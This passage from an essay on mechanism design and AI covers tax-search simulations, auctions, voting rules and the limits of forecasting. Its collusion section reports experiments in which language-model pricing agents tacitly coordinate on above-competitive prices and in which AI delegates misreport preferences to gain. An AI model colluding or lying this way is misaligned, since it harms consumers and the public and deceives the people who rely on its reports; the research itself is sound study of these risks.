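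A better negotiator, human or AI, can't avoid this because of the revelation principle, which Dube (2026) calls the workhorse of the field in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*. For any mechanism in which everyone is doing the best they can given what the others do, a simpler mechanism can reach the same result by asking people directly for their private information and making honesty optimal. So if no honest mechanism can guarantee a result, then no haggling, mediation or exchange between chatbots can either, as long as the information stays private.

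Group A's offer to compensate B for X has the same problem. That calculation assumed that everyone knew the table. In practice B would overstate its loss and A would understate its gain, so they might not reach a deal that would benefit both. In 1990 George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if everyone has a veto, the chance of carrying out a worthwhile project can shrink towards zero as the group grows. This is one justification for compulsory taxes. If people can't opt out, some mechanisms can choose the best project, balance the budget and make honesty each person's best strategy on average, but some people may end up worse off.

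### Letting a computer search for the mechanism

VCG works for almost any set of options, but the town loses 230 points because of that generality. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for a mechanism that suits one particular problem. The designer lists the preferences each participant might have and how likely they are. The program then chooses the probability of each outcome and the payments for every combination of reports. It maximises a goal such as total welfare, subject to the constraint that nobody gains by reporting false preferences.

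If the mechanism may use chance, this is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely. But the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 100 residents and three possible sets of preferences each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, a 48-digit number.

Later researchers replaced the list with a neural network that takes in bids and produces an allocation and prices. They trained it on simulated bidders to raise revenue, and penalised it for regret, the most that any bidder could have gained by lying. This made the approach usable for larger auctions, though *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* points out that it isn't guaranteed to find the best mechanism.

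The mechanism also removes the incentive to lie only approximately. To measure regret, the program has to find the most profitable lie, and if its search misses that lie, it underestimates how much a bidder could gain by lying. Dube mentions that this underestimation is a known problem, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) is devoted to it. A bidder with a more powerful AI system could find lies that the designer's search missed.

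Other designs make honesty exactly optimal from the start. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) cites several "affine maximizer" auctions, in which a network sets the weights in a generalised version of VCG. Bidders do best by being honest whatever the weights are. Another approach is to offer buyers a take-it-or-leave-it price, one buyer at a time. A buyer can't improve her price by lying, because it is fixed before she answers.

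In some settings of this kind, well-chosen fixed prices provably achieve at least half of the best possible result. Reinforcement learning can do better by learning whom to approach next and what to charge. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), learned prices achieved close to the best possible total welfare with up to 20 buyers and 5 items. They beat fixed prices by the most when buyers' values were correlated, because one buyer's refusal then helps predict how much the next buyer values an item.

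However, no search can find a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose a town divides repair jobs among n contractors, and only the contractors know how long each job would take them. A 2023 proof shows that any strategy-proof method (one where no contractor can gain by lying) that assigns the jobs without using chance may, in the worst case, take n times as long as the ideal assignment. AI can also help find such limits. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) used an AI-guided search to find a new bound for a simple rule in which chance decides whether the buyer or the seller names a price.

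Researchers have begun using language models to extend automated design from auctions to public policy. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a hospital policy written as a short program. A simulator scores each version by how it performs when healthcare providers respond in their own interest, subject to limits on safety and access. Officials can read the resulting policy, unlike a neural network. But a policy that works with simulated providers may still fail with real ones, who can respond in ways nobody programmed. A town would also have to specify how likely each set of preferences is, which it could learn only by asking the residents whose answers it doesn't trust.

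### Delegates that find the profitable lie

To use Group C's trick under the Borda count, voters must know the rule and roughly how others will vote. Parties and lobbyists have long known both, and AI delegates could give everyone that knowledge. Three projects can be ranked in only six ways and five in 120, so a delegate with a forecast of the other votes could try every ranking. Some rules might still be harder to exploit when information is limited. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100,000 neural networks that found the Borda count comparatively easy to manipulate and instant-runoff voting comparatively difficult.

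Language models can already gain by misreporting their preferences, but not reliably. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested them on rules that match two sides by preference, as when a city assigns pupils to schools. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places from first choices before considering second choices, agents that misreported often got a better match. Under a more complicated rule, agents that misreported often hurt themselves, even where a profitable lie existed.

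Language models also don't always identify when honesty is the best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two language models bid in a VCG auction for a single item, where bidding one's true value is optimal. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, although its bids were close to its true value. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the errors were harmless here, but they might not be if the bidders' values were closer together.

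A resident also has to decide what to tell her own delegate. Dube proves that honesty is her best choice exactly when the delegate is loyal, meaning that no other description would get a better response for her than an honest one. If a platform programmed its delegates to halve every claim, residents would learn to double theirs. The council would then count only half the gains of anyone who was still honest, even under a strategy-proof mechanism.

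### Collusion

Strategy-proof mechanisms protect against one liar at a time. Suppose the town runs VCG with all 100 residents reporting separately. If everyone is honest, X wins and nobody pays, because no single resident's report changes the result. A member of group B could get Y instead by claiming she would lose 1,000 points from X, but she would pay 138 points for an outcome that is 8 points better for her.

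But if two members of B make this claim, they pay nothing. The mechanism charges only residents whose own report changes the result, and here either report is enough for Y to win without the other. Two people out of 100 can thus choose the town's project for free.

VCG is less vulnerable to collusion when it is used to sell items to individual bidders. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that colluders in such auctions lower their bids but don't win more items, and that they substantially reduce total welfare only if the coalition is large. In the town, everyone gets the same project, so a small coalition can impose its choice on everyone else.

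The two residents have to trust each other, since either would owe 138 points if the other backed out. AI delegates might cooperate like this without an explicit agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The models could see both firms' past prices but had no other way to communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In a February 2026 update with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

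Plans to avoid price wars seem to be part of the reason. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an earlier model's plans, it set higher prices. In a related test from 2024, two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions stressed that low bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when the instructions stressed that high bids win more often. A council that buys roads or school meals from firms with AI bidders could overpay for the same reason.

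Such collusion breaks down under some conditions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that two similar, patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. The margin fell to 10% when one agent cared only about the short run, and to 7% when one had less data on its competitor's prices. It was 36% with three agents, but 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did little to reduce collusion, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

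Warnings in the agents' instructions are a weak remedy for collusion. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor lowered them most. Users may also unintentionally make collusion worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), collusion became more stable as a language model repeatedly improved the agents' instructions.

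These experiments are about prices, and collusion could be harder or easier in public decisions. It may be harder because a town may choose a major project only once in a decade, whereas firms meet every day and can punish a rival who undercuts them. It may be easier because thousands of residents might use delegates built on the same model. Given similar instructions, these delegates could make the same false claim without communicating, and under VCG two of them would be enough to manipulate the outcome.

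### Checking reports against records

AI can also make lying harder. If group B's loss from X consists of noise and longer journeys, a program could estimate it from maps, noise readings and travel records. Even a rough estimate could help, because when the council adds up reported gains, B has to exaggerate its loss from X and its gain from Y by a combined total of more than about 3.7 points per person to get X replaced with Y. But these records can't show people's tastes, such as whether a member of group C prefers Z to X.

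The council would need only some residents' records. B's lie improves each member's result by 8 points, so if the council checks one resident in 20, a fine of more than 160 points makes the lie unprofitable on average. But if a program misreads a record, an honest resident could lose more than 160 points over a claim involving 2 points.

Checking people's answers reduces their privacy, even when the checks are accurate. The obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found would disappear if an AI system could learn the lowest price the owner of the field would accept. But the town could then offer her one dollar more than that and keep nearly all of the gain, whereas keeping her price secret had given her a share. Secret ballots protect voters for a similar reason, since an employer can't punish a vote he can't see. A system that checked whether people had voted sincerely would need a record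 of what they really wanted.

Residents might have to reveal less to the council if their own AI delegates checked the records and told it only whether each claim was accurate. But the council would then be relying on software that represents the people whose claims are being checked.

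## Using AI to search for tax and redistribution rules

A tax office can check what people earn, but not what they could have earned by working harder. James Mirrlees built the modern theory of income tax around this problem in 1971. If a government could observe ability, it could charge able people a fixed amount however much they worked, and the tax would give them no reason to work less. Since it can't, it has to tax income instead, and every increase in the rate reduces what people gain by earning more. The optimal-tax problem is to find the schedule of rates that scores highest on a given welfare function after people have adjusted their work in response.

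### A formula for the top rate

Economists measure this adjustment with the elasticity of income, e, which is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. If e is 0.25, raising a tax rate from 50% to 55% cuts the share people keep by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, and their incomes fall by about 2.5%.

In 2001 Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best rates based on quantities that economists can try to estimate. For the top bracket it is:

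τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the value to society of an extra dollar for a top earner, relative to an extra dollar of public revenue. The number a is m / (m − z), where z is the income at which the bracket starts and m is the average income of the people in it.

Suppose the bracket starts at 400,000 dollars and the people in it earn 600,000 on average, so a is 3. If e is 0.25 and the government only wants to maximize revenue from them, so that G is 0, the best rate is 1 / 1.75, or about 57%. If the rate rises from 50% to 51%, the average top earner pays another 1% on the 200,000 dollars above the threshold, which is 2,000 dollars. But they also keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, which is 2% less, so they earn 0.5% less. The government loses the 1,500 dollars it would have collected on that 3,000 dollars of income, so the increase still brings in 500 dollars per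 person. At 57% the gain and the loss are both 2,000 dollars, and above 57% a further increase loses money.

The best rate depends heavily on e. With the same incomes, it is 77% if e is 0.1 and 40% if e is 0.5. Raising G from 0 to 0.2 lowers the original 57% rate only to 52%. So people who agree on how much a rich person's dollar matters can still disagree widely about the tax if they disagree about e.

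The formula also assumes that people make a single decision about how much to work and that one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else's income. Estimating e from past data is also a problem because, as Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976, people's behaviour under old policies may not show how they would respond to a new one.

### How the AI Economist works

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) searches for tax rules instead of using the formula. It uses reinforcement learning to train both the workers in a small simulated economy and a social planner that sets their taxes.

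The economy is a grid on which four or ten workers move around, gather wood and stone, and trade these materials for coins. A worker can also use one unit of each to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill. Every action takes labour. A simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each.

The workers start out knowing nothing about the economy. Each one learns to maximise this utility:

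u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

C is the number of coins the worker has, and L is the worker's total labour so far. The positive number η determines how quickly extra coins lose value as a worker gets richer. The workers specialise without being assigned jobs. Skilled builders learn to buy materials, and the others learn to gather and sell them.

The planner can observe incomes, possessions and market prices, but not skill, the restriction Mirrlees studied. At the start of each tax year it sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. Everyone faces the same schedule, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers.

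The researchers trained planners on two objectives. One is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. The other is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. For N workers, equality is 1 − N/(N − 1) × the Gini index, so it is 1 if all workers have the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins, productivity is 160 and equality is about 0.42, so their product is about 67. If a tax left the workers with 20, 25, 30 and 65 coins, productivity would fall to 140, but equality would rise to about 0.67 and the product to about 93.

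Training is difficult because the planner and the workers are both learning. When the planner changes the rates, the workers' best behaviour changes, and when the workers change their behaviour, so does the score of every schedule. The researchers therefore trained them in stages:

1. The workers learn without taxes for 50 million steps. The cost of labour starts low and rises gradually, because beginners who face the full cost tend to conclude that work never pays and stop trying.
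2. The researchers introduce taxes, starting with a low ceiling on the rates. They make the planner choose almost at random, so the workers learn how to respond to many different schedules.
3. They gradually let the planner favour schedules that score well. The workers continue to adapt to whatever it chooses.
4. The two go on learning together until they have completed a billion steps with taxes.

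If the planner started optimising too soon, its score did not improve, because it was evaluating tax rates by the behaviour of workers who had not yet learned how to respond to them.

### What the AI planner achieved

The researchers first tested the method on a simple economy that meets the assumptions of Saez's formula, with 100 workers who each make one decision. The planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as the formula. In the larger economy, where workers trade over ten years, the planner did better than the formula, an untaxed market and a version of the US federal income tax.

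The first version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) reported a 16% gain, but the article published in 2022 reported smaller gains.

| Version | Workers | Objective | Gain over Saez's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2022 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 12% |
| 2022 | 10 | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 4 | Weighted average of utilities | 8% |
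| 2022 | 10 | Weighted average of utilities | 2% |

In the 2022 results, the gains are smaller with ten workers than with four. Two population sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect larger gains in a country with millions of workers.

Saez's formula fell short mainly because it doesn't account for trade. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When the planner raised that rate, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less too. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at 0.87, but the formula worked best in this economy with a value of about 3. In the earlier example, where a is 3, these values would give top rates of 28% and 10%.

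The researchers gave the formula the better elasticity value, which they found by rerunning the whole simulated economy with many different values. This makes the comparison fair to the formula, and perhaps generous, since a real government can't rerun its economy to find the right elasticity.

The winning tax schedules look strange. In the main four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets just below and above. This moved 46% more wealth from the most skilled worker to the others than the other tax systems did. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of such schedules. The planner found similar rates when they repeated the training, so the pattern isn't random. But it found quite different rates when they changed who lived near the wood. A legislature would find it hard to defend a tax schedule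 that nobody can explain and that might change depending on who lives near which resources.

The 2020 version tested a tax schedule the AI had learned on people recruited online, who played in the economy for real money. With simulated workers, the AI's schedule had balanced equality and productivity 16% better than Saez's formula. With people, the two did about equally well, although the AI's schedule did better on a measure that gives poorer players more weight. The researchers have never recommended using these taxes. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a proof of concept and advises against using its learned policies in actual policymaking.

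### Tax avoidance that nobody programmed

The simulated workers can't hide income, but the richer ones learned to pay less tax by choosing when to earn it. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10% on everything else, a simplified version of the planner's schedule. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76.5 coins a year, or 153 in total. If she earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second, she pays only 92.5, because half of her income is above 160, where the rate is 10%.

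Earning everything in one year lowers her tax only if the rate falls as income rises. If the rate were instead 10% up to 160 coins and 60% above that, it would raise her tax from 32 coins to 112. So the researchers saw no such avoidance under the US schedule, where rates only go up. The AI's taxes lost more revenue when workers avoided more, but they still raised the most overall.

A government could use simulated taxpayers to test a draft law, and they might find some of the loopholes that tax lawyers would otherwise find after it passed. In this example, the government could close the loophole by taxing the average of two years' income, which makes the total 153 coins either way. The workers could then search for a way around the new rule.

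### Language models as taxpayers and planners

The AI Economist's simulated workers are rewarded based only on their coins and labour. Two projects from 2025 used language models as the workers instead, in the hope that they would respond to taxes more like people do.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025) uses language models to simulate 100 workers, each with an age, occupation and outlook. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as punishment for success. The researchers drew the workers' skills from US income data. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and a planner, also a language model, adjusts the tax rates once a year by up to 20 percentage points per bracket.

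During the simulation, the models learn from their instructions, which list what they have tried and how well it worked, rather than from retraining. The planner did better with longer tax years because the workers took about 120 steps to adjust to new rates. It reached 90% of the best achievable welfare with tax years of 128 steps, but only 62% with years of 8 steps.

In the main test, the language model's tax schedule raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, while a schedule the researchers label "Saez" raised it by 114%. The paper's abstract claims an improvement over Saez's solutions, but its detailed results show the opposite. The researchers found the "Saez" schedule by starting from the language model's schedule and trying small changes to it, so the result doesn't clearly favor economic theory either. The language model seems to have found a good range of schedules, and a conventional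 search then found a better one within that range.

The 93% gain is probably weak evidence about real taxes. In this test, a language model also judged whether each worker was satisfied with the tax system, and a dissatisfied worker could lose half her utility. Changing that judgment to satisfied would double her score, even if she earned and worked the same amount. A large part of the gain could therefore come from the model's predictions of what an entrepreneur or a teacher would find acceptable.

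*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months, and their choices affect prices, wages, savings and interest rates. Each month a language model decides how willing each household is to work and how much of its money it spends. Another language model, the planner, reviews everyone's income and wealth and sets the tax rates. The measure of success is again equality multiplied by productivity, though here productivity means average wealth.

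The planner did about as well as Saez's formula and the US tax for the first 40 months, and then did better than both. The researchers give no overall figure for how much better. They repeated the test with two other language models as planner and got similar results, though performance dropped slightly near the end with GPT-4o. Under the planner, inflation settled at about 8%, higher than under Saez's formula, while unemployment stayed between 2% and 5%. That inflation rate is four times the 2% many central banks aim for, though Wang and colleagues call it healthy.

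The two kinds of simulation produced conflicting results about how taxes affect productivity. In the AI Economist, the untaxed market always had the highest productivity because taxes discouraged work, while in TaxAgent's economy it had the lowest. The definitions of productivity differ, which may explain some of this, but a government that wanted to know whether a tax cut would make the country richer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which simulation it used.

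TaxAgent's planner also had no fixed welfare function. Its prompt included recent equality and productivity levels and gave it "total freedom" over tax rates to build the society it considered best. The trade-off between rich and poor households therefore depended on the model's training, and another model might have chosen differently.

### Democratic AI

Simulated taxpayers can't meaningfully vote on whether they like the result. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to win the votes of real people playing an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back.

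Three of the rules come from political philosophy. The table shows what each rule would pay out if the rich player put in 5 of her 10 coins and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund would then grow from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 times one's own contribution | 8.0 | 3.2 |
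| Liberal egalitarian | The fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under strict egalitarianism, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes, so she loses money by contributing, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute more but preserved the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule pays the rich player 2.5 coins for the 5 she put in. Poor players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat and there was less money to share.

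The researchers looked for a more popular rule as follows:

1. They recorded how several thousand people played the game under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. They also wrote a formula for how the imitations would vote, based on how much a player gets back relative to her starting coins, since this had predicted real votes best.
3. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible.
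4. They had new groups of people play ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and then vote on which to use for a final, paid game. They added the new data to the old and repeated the process.

The chance of playing the final game under a rule equaled that rule's share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The main experiments had 4,776 participants.

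| Rival to the AI's rule | Voters | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, because it rewards people for the fraction of their coins they contribute. But it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of theirs. It therefore helps those who started with little and punishes free riders, rich or poor. Unlike the AI Economist's tax schedules, it is simple enough to put into words. The researchers kept the rule simple by giving the AI no memory of earlier rounds.

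The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they didn't reward poor players enough for contributing most of what they had.

The fourth rival is the most relevant to the AI Economist because its designer was trained on simulated players who, much like the AI Economist's workers, only maximised their own earnings. It learned to pay mostly the three poor players, who make up three quarters of the voters. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poor players lost out as well. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two AI rules were about equally popular. So self-interested simulated players seem to have been a good enough stand-in for real people only when everyone started equal.

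### Does winning a majority show a benefit to everyone?

A majority vote shows that most people prefer one rule to another, but not whether the minority gains or how much it loses. In the town example, project X would beat the fallback by 65 votes to 35, even though every member of group B would lose 2 points. When voters chose between the AI's rule and the liberal egalitarian rule, 55% chose the AI's and 45% chose the other. In the most unequal groups, the AI's rule got 47%, which is too close to half to show that either rule was more popular.

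According to a preprint of *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues asked participants separately which referee would make everyone better off, which would make the majority better off, and which would be better for them personally.

The game also protects minorities in a way that most taxes don't. A player who dislikes the rule can contribute nothing and keep all her coins, so no majority can leave her with less than she started with. The rule that favoured the poor players lost because the rich player could refuse to fund it. If contributions had been compulsory, it might well have won the votes of the three poor players in every group. A taxpayer can work less or move away, but both require sacrifices, and someone who depends on a public service has even less bargaining power.

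In a small run of the LLM Economist without this protection, three simulated workers elected one of themselves each year to set the taxes. Two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than they had. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the objective. They argue that the danger is less of a concern in the game because the majority are the poorer players. That reasoning would not apply to group B in the town, or to any minority that is also poor.

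### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". For example, a school's exam results may be a fair guide to how much its pupils learn, until the government pays schools by exam results and they teach little beyond what the exams cover. The same thing happens when a program searches for the policy with the highest score. If the score leaves out something that people care about, the program will select a policy that sacrifices it for even a tiny gain in the score. The more policies the program can try, the more likely it is to find such a policy.

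Tax avoidance in the AI Economist shows how taxpayers can make a measure misleading. The tax schedule uses one year's income to measure how much a worker can afford to pay. The workers lowered their tax by moving income between years, without becoming any poorer.

The planner's own scores also leave things out. When it maximises equality times productivity, labour doesn't count. If the four workers with 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins all laboured twice as long to earn one more coin each, the score would rise by 4. The richest worker's coins don't count either. If she had 200 coins instead of 100, productivity would rise from 160 to 260, but equality would fall from 0.42 to 0.26 and the score would stay at about 67. This holds for any number of workers, as long as the same person remains the richest. Some people may be happy with that, but it is hard to see from the phrase "equality times productivity".

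The planner's other objective does count labour, but it can penalise a Pareto improvement. It weights each worker's utility by 1 divided by her income and then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose one worker has an income of 10 and a utility of 2, and another has an income of 40 and a utility of 8. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 3.2. If the second worker's income rises to 90 and her utility to 12, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and the score falls to 3.0, although nobody is worse off. A planner trained on this score could discourage her from earning more even if discouraging her helped nobody else. Fixing the weights before the search begins would prevent this.

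TaxAgent's measure may have a similar flaw. Its productivity formula adds up households' wealth without correcting for prices. If that wealth is in current money, inflation of 8% a year would more than double the measure over ten years even if no one produced more. This can't explain all the results, because the untaxed market had the highest inflation and still scored worst. But it could exaggerate the AI planner's lead over Saez's formula, under which inflation was lower.

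Adding missing items to the score only helps if somebody has noticed they are missing. Another safeguard is to judge the finished policy by something the program was not trained on. Democratic AI trained its program to maximise votes predicted by a formula. The program could have exploited that formula, for instance by favouring poor players, because an extra coin raises the relative payout of a player with 2 coins five times as much as that of a player with 10. The researchers then had new people play under the resulting rule and cast real votes, and most still chose it.

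## Checking how much a central decision-maker can know

A tax schedule that works well for simulated workers benefits a country only if real taxpayers respond the same way. The government also needs facts about millions of people and firms, such as which factory has spare machines or which worker would take a second job. Some economists have argued for a century that no central authority can gather these facts, however powerful its computers.

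### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas warned about using past behaviour to predict responses to a new policy, because people act partly on what they expect the government to do, and a new policy changes those expectations. This warning is known as the Lucas critique. His paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* works through the example of a tax credit for firms that buy machines.

Suppose a machine costs 100,000 dollars and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm pays 14% a year to finance it. If the firm buys the machine, uses it for a year and sells it, that year costs 114,000 − 85,000 = 29,000 dollars. Now the government offers a credit of 10% of the price. If everyone expects the credit to last, the price of used machines also falls by a tenth, because buyers can get new ones at a discount. The firm gains much more by buying now if everyone expects the credit to end within the year,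 because it can then sell the used machine for as much as it would have without the credit.

| Credit this year | What firms expect next year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|
| None | No credit | $29,000 |
| 10% | The same credit | $26,100 |
| None | A one-in-five chance of a credit | $30,700 |
| 10% | No credit | $17,600 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by 2,900 dollars. A one-year credit that comes about every five years lowers it by 13,100 dollars, 4.5 times as much. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion. The best estimates of the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every tax change as permanent, so they would have been far too low for a temporary credit. Lucas expected a smaller error if firms took longer to adjust.

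His better-known example is about inflation. Suppose output rises half a percent above its trend for every point of inflation that people didn't expect, because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. If people expect 2%, an economist will find that output is 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation. But if the government then aims for 4% every year, people will come to expect it and the extra output will disappear.

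Lucas still thought that economists could make good predictions about stable, well-understood rules, such as a credit that starts automatically in every recession. He saw no reason to hope for accurate predictions of one-off measures.

An AI system trained on past data has the same problem, and more data won't help if it all comes from the old policy. The AI Economist partly avoids this because its simulated workers learn again under each new tax schedule. But the accuracy of its predictions then depends on whether real people want the same things as the simulated workers and learn in the same way.

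### Testing a simulation before relying on it

Suppose a town is thinking of making its buses free, and a simulation predicts that car traffic will fall. The council can test this prediction in three ways.

1. In a backtest, the simulation predicts the effect of a past change from the information available beforehand. The council could try this with Tallinn, which made public transport free for its residents in 2013. However, a language model has probably read about what happened there, so it may remember the result instead of predicting it.
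2. In a pilot, the town makes a few bus lines free for six months. But hardly anyone sells a car because of a six-month offer, so the pilot may understate the effect of a permanent change. With Lucas's tax credit the error went the other way, since firms hurried to use the temporary offer.
3. In a randomised trial, the town gives free passes to 1,000 residents picked by lot and compares them with 1,000 others. If 45% of the first group and 50% of the second drive to work, the passes probably made the difference, though the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. But the trial can't show what happens when everybody rides free. The buses may fill up, and the emptier roads may tempt other people to drive.

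The council learns most about the simulation if its developers publish a prediction before the pilot or trial begins. Otherwise the developers can adjust the simulation until it matches the results.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, are more sceptical about testing. They point out that the usual measure of a prediction's accuracy doesn't work here, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't choose. This is true of a single decision by a single town, but a randomised trial estimates a policy's average effect on a group, and developers can check a simulation against many such trials.

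Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulated people in policy. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, because the historical records used to check them may reflect past discrimination. The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and decide which outcomes count. The official record should show who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. These conditions matter even when a simulation is accurate. The researchers give the example of a simulation of immigrants, which could help a government design better services for them or find the most effective way to deport them.

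One of their requirements seems too strong. If a simulation's output differs from what a community reports about itself, they count this as a failure of the simulation. But people can be wrong about their own behaviour, and Park and colleagues' interviews did not help predict how the same people played games for money. A community's objection is a good reason to look for an error, but the error might not be in the simulation.

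A simulation that is too weak to justify a policy may still help to choose which policies to test. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a system for this purpose and applied it to harms from AI in the news media. For political manipulation, members of the public had suggested 31 measures, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. These can form 2³¹, or about 2 billion, combinations. The system searches them as follows:

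1. It starts with three short stories, set about five years in the future, in which the harm occurs.
2. A language model rewrites each story as if a particular combination of measures were in force.
3. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, estimates how severe and widespread the harm is in the old and new stories.
4. The system scores the combination as αM − βC + γD. M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost as judged by experts, D is public support for the measures, and the user chooses the weights α, β and γ.
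5. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far, looks for higher scores.

The search selected only a few cheap and popular measures when the weights were equal, but many when reducing harm had more weight. Barnett and colleagues stress that M measures perceived harm, not actual harm. A language model can easily write a story in which a disclosure rule works, and readers may find it convincing even if the rule would fail in practice. The cost estimates are also rough, since the researchers rated costs on a four-step scale and agreed only moderately. They present the system as a way to narrow down the options before expensive evaluations such as randomised trials, which seems a reasonable use.

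### Forecasting an event and knowing an effect

AI systems have become good at forecasting events. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts by their squared error, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to something that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with unusually good records, averaged 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty, and the best language model averaged 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026 if the trend continued, so the superforecasters' lead may already be gone.

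Even a system that answered every such question correctly might still be unable to identify a policy's effects. Suppose a central bank usually cuts interest rates when the economy looks weak. The table covers 100 quarters and gives the chance that unemployment rises in each situation.

| Outlook | Quarters with a cut | Chance of a rise | Quarters without a cut | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
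| Weak | 40 | 70% | 10 | 90% |
| Strong | 10 | 10% | 40 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 58% | 50 | 34% |

A rate cut lowers the risk of rising unemployment in both situations. But a forecaster who knows only whether the bank has cut rates should put that risk at 58% after a cut and 34% otherwise. These forecasts are correct and would score well in a forecasting tournament. A government that mistook them for the effects of the bank's decision would conclude that cutting rates causes unemployment.

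Better information about the outlook would solve the problem in this table, but a forecaster can score well without that information. Lucas noted a similar problem with the economic models of the 1970s. Their users kept adjusting them to correct for recent errors, which made short-term forecasts more accurate but showed nothing about the long-term results of a new policy.

Predicting the results of experiments is a more relevant test, because an experiment measures an effect. Earlier research that Barnett and colleagues cite found that language models can sometimes predict these results better than human forecasters. The findings would be most relevant to a council's decision if the experiments resembled its policy in size and duration.

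### The socialist calculation debate

A planner who could predict every response would still need to know what people want and what each firm can produce. Economists have argued about this since 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not calculate rationally.

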